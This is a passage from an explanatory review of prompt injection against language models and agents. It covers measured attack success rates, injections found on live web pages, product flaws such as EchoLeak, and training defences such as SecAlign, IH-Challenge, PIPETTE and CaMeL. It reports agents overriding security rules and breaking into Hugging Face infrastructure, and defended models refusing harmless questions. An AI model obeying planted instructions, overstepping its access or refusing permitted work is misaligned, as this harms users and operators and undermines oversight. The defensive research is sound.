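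Results for a single model can vary just as much with the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

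Such figures are not a record of steady progress or decline. The later Opus 4.8 was less resistant to attacks in coding. An attacker that adapted to it succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat, though this attacker may have been stronger. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% on the Gray Swan test is more informative because it compares two models on the same test.

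The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the formula given earlier would predict 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The real rate rises more slowly because, as in CAISI's tests, some targets are much harder to break than others.

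### Instructions planted on public web pages

While red-team studies measure what attackers could do, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) measured what people are actually doing. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss the subject. Fewer than half of the matches remained, leaving 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to about 15,300.

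This is probably an undercount, because a search for known phrases misses injections that are worded differently, and a careful attacker has good reason to avoid known phrases.

In the main crawl, 81% of the injections came from the site's own operator. Another 18% were in material that contributors supplied, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and other user posts. A few sites and stock phrases account for most of the injections, with 54 templates covering 95% of them. The most common template is a request for the model to return random numbers.

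The aims also differ from those in the red-team scenarios. About 4,000 injections are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect AI visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. A site owner who tells models not to summarise an article interferes with what the user asked for, but many people would consider that a dispute over who controls the article rather than an attack on the user. Around 70% of the injections are in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

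Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. The models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, with the smaller models obeying most often. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The structure evidently helps a model tell that a line isn't part of the article, so developers who strip it out to save tokens may be making injections more effective.

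In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search for prompt injections on the public web. It looked for known injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. It found pranks, such as a request that the assistant change its tone, and some guidance that it considered helpful, such as a request to add context to a summary. Other sites tried to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A small number of injections aimed to steal data or delete files, but they were mostly crude and looked to Google like experiments or pranks.

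Google also reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could come from a small number of pages. Its search left out most social media, where others have seen injections.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published the same week by Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, describes ten injections on live websites, including two that try to make an agent send money. Sewani reaches the more alarming conclusion that attackers are actively using the technique, and that shared templates suggest organised tooling.

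The ten examples don't establish that much. Sewani shows the text on each page, but no agent that obeyed it and no victim. Some of the pages also look less sinister than he suggests. One contains an instruction to use the word "cows" throughout the summary, and another contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle. The shared templates could just mean that people copy injections they have seen online. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the two reports, notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint also sells protection against such attacks.

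### Flaws in working products

Researchers have also shown that injections can work against products that people use. The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by sending a single email, even if the recipient didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

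EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration, but it was more worrying than most laboratory tests because Aim Security didn't choose the product's defences or switch them off, and an attacker needed only an email address.

A demonstration on a purpose-built system is weaker evidence. In August 2026, Forcepoint published a test of an email summariser that its researchers had set up. Gibney reports in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* that hidden text in an email changed the summary every time. The summariser had no safeguards, so the test shows what can happen when a developer adds none, but not how commercial email assistants would perform.

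Some flaws in agents would remain even if models never followed instructions from unauthorized sources. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can act on a user's behalf. Another extension could trigger some of Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, because the software didn't check whether a click had come from the user. Training the model to rank roles correctly wouldn't have helped, because the error was in the ordinary software around it.

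Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers to get a favourable review if a reviewer gives the paper to a language model. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding such instructions in 17 preprints, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. One co-author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who were using AI against the rules.

That defence is plausible for an instruction that would expose the reviewer, but much less so for one that asks for praise. If a model obeyed a request for praise, the victims would be the journal or conference and the researchers whose papers lost a place. Nikkei found that people tried this, but not that any instruction changed a review, which would be hard to establish without the reviewer's cooperation.

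Researchers carried out the successful attacks in EchoLeak and the laboratory tests. There have also been real attempts on public web pages and in research papers, but nobody has shown that these caused harm. The lack of named victims is only modestly reassuring, because users often can't tell that an injection has happened, and a company that finds out may not want to publish it.

### Why low rates still matter

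Most users have probably not noticed a problem, partly because injections are rare on the web. In the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues, about eight pages per million contained one. If a model follows 1% of them, an agent that reads pages at random will follow about one injection for every 12 million pages, and many of those will only be meant to protect a site's content or detect AI visitors.

An attacker sees the same rates differently. Suppose a café owner hides a line on a popular travel page asking assistants to recommend the café, and assistants obey 0.5% of the time. If assistants read the page for 20,000 people, about 100 of them will get the recommendation. The owner doesn't need to know which 100. In general, an attack is worth making if

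$$p\,v>c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $v$ is the value of a success to the attacker and $c$ is the cost of an attempt. Adding a line to a web page or sending another email costs almost nothing, so even a very small $p$ can be enough.

Repeated attempts on Opus 4.5 gained less than the simple formula predicts because attacks almost never succeeded in some scenarios. Spreading attempts across many targets avoids that limit, because the expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the average success rate, even if attacks on some targets never succeed. If the targets all run the same model, the outcomes may also be closely linked, so that an attack works on nearly all of them or almost none.

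An attacker can also make most of the attempts on their own account, where failures don't warn the victim. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is the success rate of attempts made while searching for a working attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again. The first attack a victim receives could therefore be much more likely to succeed than 0.5%, though probably less than half the time, because a real attacker can't rehearse with the victim's exact conversation.

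An attacker can also send an injection directly to a chosen person's assistant by email, so the rarity of injections on the web gives that person little protection.

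## Can models be trained to follow only the right instructions?

Training can make a model much better at choosing between conflicting instructions, and preference tuning is one method that works. But attackers who adapt still beat the trained models fairly often, and some of this training has made models worse at ordinary tasks.

### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed ranking instructions by the role they come from and training models to defer to the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. They compare a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so a stranger's code can reach private data as easily as the owner's can. Real operating systems solve this by giving programs different levels of privilege. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies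 via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to train GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels.

OpenAI now uses four levels: system, developer, user and tool, from most to least trusted. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible answers, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the answers that satisfy role $i$, counting from the most trusted. Then

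$$\mathcal{B}_i=\begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some answer is in both sets,}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model goes down the list of roles and keeps each role's constraints only if some answer can still satisfy everything kept so far.

Suppose the system text requires a valid JSON object, and the user asks the model to include the word "kiwi" and then to write in plain prose. A JSON object can contain "kiwi", so the model follows that request, but it drops the request for prose because no JSON object is plain prose. It could answer {"fruit": "kiwi"}.

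This example treats the user's two requests separately, but the formula, read literally, combines everything a role asks for. The user's set would then contain only prose answers with the word "kiwi". None of these is a JSON object, so the model would ignore both requests. Guo and colleagues write that the model should ignore only the conflicting instructions, so they presumably intend the requests to be treated separately.

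The formula also leaves room for prompt injection when the instructions don't conflict. In the earlier bridge example, an answer that gives both the opening year and the designer's name satisfies both the user and the stranger, so a model following the formula would answer the stranger too.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, define conflict more broadly, to include any instruction that asks for something outside what more trusted roles have authorised. This excludes the stranger's question, but it requires the model to judge what the user authorised.

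That judgement depends on the task. In one of their examples, the system text forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider's email asks when the next model will be released. The question is just information to report if the user wants a summary of new emails, but if the user wants the agent to reply to them, it becomes a request to act on, which conflicts with the system text.

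### Training against a live attacker

Guo and colleagues, all at OpenAI, built IH-Challenge as a set of reinforcement learning tasks that follow three design rules:

- The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, so a failure reflects the model's priorities and not a lack of ability.
- A short Python program can grade every answer. A model acting as judge can make mistakes, and training would teach the other model to exploit them.
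- No shortcut works on every task. A model could protect a secret password by refusing whenever a prompt mentions passwords, so some tasks include a password that isn't confidential and count a refusal as a failure.

Each task contains a trusted instruction, a grading program and a gap for a message from a less trusted role. During training, an attacking model fills the gap by proposing a message, checking whether the current version of the defended model fails, and revising the message within a fixed number of tries. The defended model then writes several answers to the final message, and training rewards those that satisfy the trusted instruction. The attacker's weights stay fixed, but its messages become harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

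The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also hired 127 people to attack the models and let them revise their attempts. On each task, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. GPT-5-Mini-R withstood 88.2% of these efforts, compared with 63.8% for GPT-5-Mini. The attackers averaged 52 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini-R and 33 against GPT-5-Mini, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the difference.

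The improvement was smaller on tests that were less like the training. Across 12 tests of conflicts between roles, none drawn from IH-Challenge, the average of the scores OpenAI published rose about six points, from 89% to 95%. On conflicts between the system and the developer, the score stayed at 86%.

Prompt injection results were also uneven. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal benchmark, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The internal benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, but when the researchers trained another model to attack GPT-5-Mini-R on IH-Challenge tasks, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

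OpenAI designed the training, chose the tests and ran the human trial on its own model. It has released the dataset, so others can repeat the training on models they control. But outsiders can't check the scores of GPT-5-Mini-R because it is an internal model.

### Costs in preference and refusals

GPT-5-Mini-R's answers became less appealing. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model on ordinary chat questions fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score designed to reflect user preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists both results under the heading "No capability regressions". The heading is fair for science and maths, where scores hardly changed, but not for chat.

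Training Nemotron-Cascade 2 had a similar side effect, which a later stage of RLHF repaired. The same might work here, but it could also undo some of the improvement if raters reward helpfulness without considering who gave an instruction. Guo and colleagues don't report testing this.

This kind of training can also make a model refuse needlessly. When the researchers left out the tasks that penalise refusal, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the model's helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, and its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A developer who measured only robustness would have chosen this less useful model.

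### Preference tuning as the remedy

Ordinary preference data rarely includes third-party instructions that the model should ignore. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) creates such data automatically from a public set of example instructions. One example asks for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime. The researchers add a question from another example, "Do dinosaurs exist?", to the end of the text the model processes. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. The dataset already contains both answers, so no one has to write or compare them.

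The researchers then train the model on these pairs with DPO. An earlier defence, StruQ, used only supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. A language model can give so many answers that making one more probable does little to suppress any particular alternative. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log probability of the rejected answer was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign. Both probabilities are practically zero, but an attacker can change the prompt to raise them, and would have to raise the probability further after SecAlign.

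On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the strongest attacks succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% after StruQ and 8% after SecAlign. A program optimised these attacks with full access to the model's weights, and SecAlign's training included nothing like them. SecAlign didn't lower the model's AlpacaEval score. But the test used only 208 short texts, and the injected instruction was always to print the same phrase.

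SecAlign did much worse in a later study with the same lead author. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and tested the model as an agent. They also developed the improved version that the paper is named after.

| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
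| Web navigation tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Optimised attacks that succeeded (AlpacaFarm) | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect security score on AgentDojo means little, because the model completed only 6% of its tasks and so gave an attacker little to redirect. It completed so few because SecAlign's training always put the injected instructions at the end of the text, which taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last. In many agent tasks, the last instruction is the user's request. When a user asked one model trained this way to read a landlord's notices and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

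Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the text, which alone raised AgentDojo task completion from 15.5% to 84.5%. The method also uses the model's own answers as the preferred and rejected examples. Attacks on the SEP benchmark succeeded 4.0% of the time with these answers and 36.2% of the time when the researchers used answers from GPT-5 instead. They suggest that the model was partly learning to imitate GPT-5's style instead of to ignore injections.

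The defended model even completed more AgentDojo tasks than the original. The researchers found that it had stopped making two common errors, one of which was repeating the same tool calls, but they don't know why. On three other models, task completion fell by one or two points.

One test suggests that the defended model became better at treating commands as text to work on, rather than just learning to skip over instructions in a document. When asked to paraphrase commands without carrying them out, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

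Even so, the optimised attacks worked nearly half the time, and the researchers say they haven't solved prompt injection. The adaptive tests of published defences described in the previous section had similar results.

### Learning the wrong cue

A model can also learn to refuse harmless text because it resembles an attack. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting two unrelated, harmless questions in the same prompt. The table shows how often models refused each question when both came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

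| Model and defence | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

In StruQ and SecAlign's training examples, an unrelated request near the end of the prompt was always an injection, so position was a reliable cue. Relying on that cue is a form of the attack memorisation described earlier, and it fails when a user asks two questions. The researchers didn't test the version of Meta-SecAlign that varies the injection's position, so their result is stronger evidence against StruQ and SecAlign's training examples than against preference tuning as a defence.

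Their evidence about trigger words is weaker than they suggest. They report that adding a word common in attacks makes both fine-tuned models and separate filters refuse 40–50 points more often, but in their detailed results, only two commercial or open-source filters show a jump that large. The fine-tuned models refused between 2.7 points less and 12.4 points more than the undefended ones. Removing the trigger words lowered those two filters' refusal rates by only 30 and 11 points, so other differences between the sets of prompts must explain part of the jump.

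The study also claims that defended models do worse on subjects missing from their training. But most of the average scores it reports for this match those from the two-question experiment, so they don't separate the effect of unfamiliar subjects from the effect of position.

### When correct reasoning isn't enough

Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, which might help them apply the hierarchy. Kariyappa and Suh used this reasoning to find where models go wrong. A model can overlook a relevant instruction, prioritize the wrong one, or reach the right decision and then write an answer that contradicts it.

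One study tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conversations in which the system prompt conflicted with a later user message, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. The models generally failed more often when there were more exchanges in between, especially on tasks with formatting rules. With no exchanges in between, Qwen's failures came mostly from giving priority to the wrong instruction. In longer conversations, it increasingly overlooked the system prompt's instruction.

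In most of Claude's failures on safety tasks, its reasoning was right but its answer was wrong. In one example, the system text forbade revealing a code word, and the user asked the model to rewrite the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal the word, then included the word in the pseudocode.

In a separate test, the system text told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked for an answer in French. When the request came after one intervening exchange, Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time; after eight, it never did. Yet when asked whether the instructions conflicted, or whether an answer broke the rule, it was right almost every time. As in the hidden-state experiments by Dong and colleagues, the model could detect the problem but didn't reliably act on it.

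The diagnosis of individual failures is less certain, because another language model classified the failures from the written reasoning. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that written reasoning may leave out part of what determined the answer.

### Do more attack examples help?

Developers often run an automated attacker against an agent, collect the attacks that work, and train the agent to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that collecting more attacks doesn't always produce a safer agent.

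They ran two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained copies of two models on each collection, then tested them on 40 other tasks with three kinds of attack that the training hadn't included. The table shows how many tasks the most successful kind of attack worked on.

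| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, summarizes this result by saying that agents trained on the larger collection were easier to hijack in three of four tests. That is accurate, but two of the three differences amount to one or two tasks, and for Llama, PISmith's collection was only about 7% larger than RL-Hammer's. The tests compared agents trained on different collections, so they don't show that training made any agent easier to hijack than before. The collections also came from different programs, so something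 other than size may explain the differences.

He and colleagues attribute this to the attack programs rewording the same few ideas. Both programs reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, so a program can score well without finding a new way to redirect the agent. Thousands of such rewordings, like the earlier injected questions that all began with "Who", may leave a model unprepared for anything else.

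To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and grouped the descriptions into basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far could explain a set of unfamiliar attacks. For RL-Hammer on Qwen, the score levelled off at about 0.2. The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for a successful attack that known strategies can't explain. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.6. The measure relies on a language model's descriptions and grades, but it supports the researchers' explanation better than the small differences between the trained agents do.

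Supervised fine-tuning looks safer than reinforcement learning in most rows of the table, but it also hurt performance on ordinary tasks more. Llama completed 40.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, about 16% after supervised fine-tuning, and 26–30% after reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent security may therefore come from agents that stop working when they see anything resembling a command.

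PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Qwen completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks after this training, slightly more than the 61.9% before it. Zorz reports that attackers who kept rewriting their injections succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 tasks across three models. The researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks on them worked against an undefended model, so the rates may be lower on other tasks.

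### More varied conflicts and self-play

Training on conflicts that look nothing like an attack can also help. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's goal, such as summarising a paper, from its constraints, such as using three bullet points. They found that two existing training sets, including IH-Challenge, had no conflicts between goals.

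The researchers created 9,544 such conflicts from simple text-processing instructions. In one, the system message says to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user says to swap uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. The right answer puts the user's instruction inside the tags without carrying it out. A Python program can produce both the right and the wrong answer, so DPO can use them as a preference pair.

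The researchers measured conflict resistance, which is a model's performance when instructions conflict divided by its performance on the same task without a conflict. A model that scores 80% without a conflict and 60% with one has a conflict resistance of 75%. Training on the new pairs raised average conflict resistance by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B, on benchmarks with conflicts unlike those in training. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points.

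Adding the new pairs to 6,306 older ones also worked better than using the older ones alone, by 18.0 and 10.5 points. But the combined set was two and a half times as large, so the improvement may come from the number of pairs rather than their variety. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to their models, so the gains show that a model can learn something general from artificial conflicts, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker.

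One paper begins with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents being evaluated broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, some agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in the system text. No outsider had planted those messages, so training only on examples of hostile text might not have prepared the agents for them.

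Any two levels of trust can conflict, so adding levels creates more kinds of conflict to train on. Four levels have six possible pairs, and five have ten. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* proposes a version of DPO for five levels that gives more weight to serious violations, so ignoring a safety rule counts for more than ignoring a user's preference about style.

Self-play could continually produce new conflicts by training an attacker and a defender against each other. The methods described so far train only one model at a time. IH-Challenge trains the defender against an attacker whose weights are fixed, while PIPETTE trains an attacker against a fixed agent and then trains the agent on the collected attacks. Guo and colleagues suggest training both at once but haven't tried it. They think it may require grading by a program, because without a reliable grader,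 training could reward something other than robustness. For example, an attacker might learn to fool the grader instead of the defender.

### Limits outside the model

A developer can also check the model's output before anyone uses it. In the kiwi example, a few lines of ordinary code could reject any answer that isn't valid JSON. Instructions in a user's message or a web page can't make that code accept an invalid answer, because it doesn't interpret instructions in the text it checks.

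Most rules are harder to check than that. OpenAI gives the example of a maths tutor that must help a student solve $x^2+2x+1=0$ without revealing the answer. Code could block "$x=-1$", but the model could write "negative one" or give a hint so strong that the student has little left to solve. Checking for these takes judgement, so developers often use another language model as a monitor.

Adding a monitor to GPT-5-Mini-R cut the attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1% in Guo and colleagues' human trial. Kariyappa and Suh had models review their own draft answers and rewrite any that broke the hierarchy. The better of the two monitors they tried reduced GPT-5.3's failures by 86% under fixed attacks but only 45% under adaptive ones. A monitor that is a language model can make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

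Reviewing drafts also adds a step to every request, though most requests contain no attack. Kariyappa and Suh's other monitor avoids most of this delay by checking the input while the main model is already writing, but it can't catch a model that reasons correctly and then gives the wrong answer.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, proposes CaMeL, a system that limits what untrusted text can trigger. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another model reads web pages and emails for the program but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security rules before taking any action.

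If the user asks such an agent to find out when a bridge opened and email the date to a colleague, the program fixes those steps before either model sees the article. An instruction that a stranger has planted in the article can't add another email. This protection doesn't depend on the model reading the article recognising the injection, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

The design is less suited to requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the right steps depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. It also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model that reads the article could still be misled into returning the designer's name instead of the year. The agent would then email the wrong information to the intended recipient.
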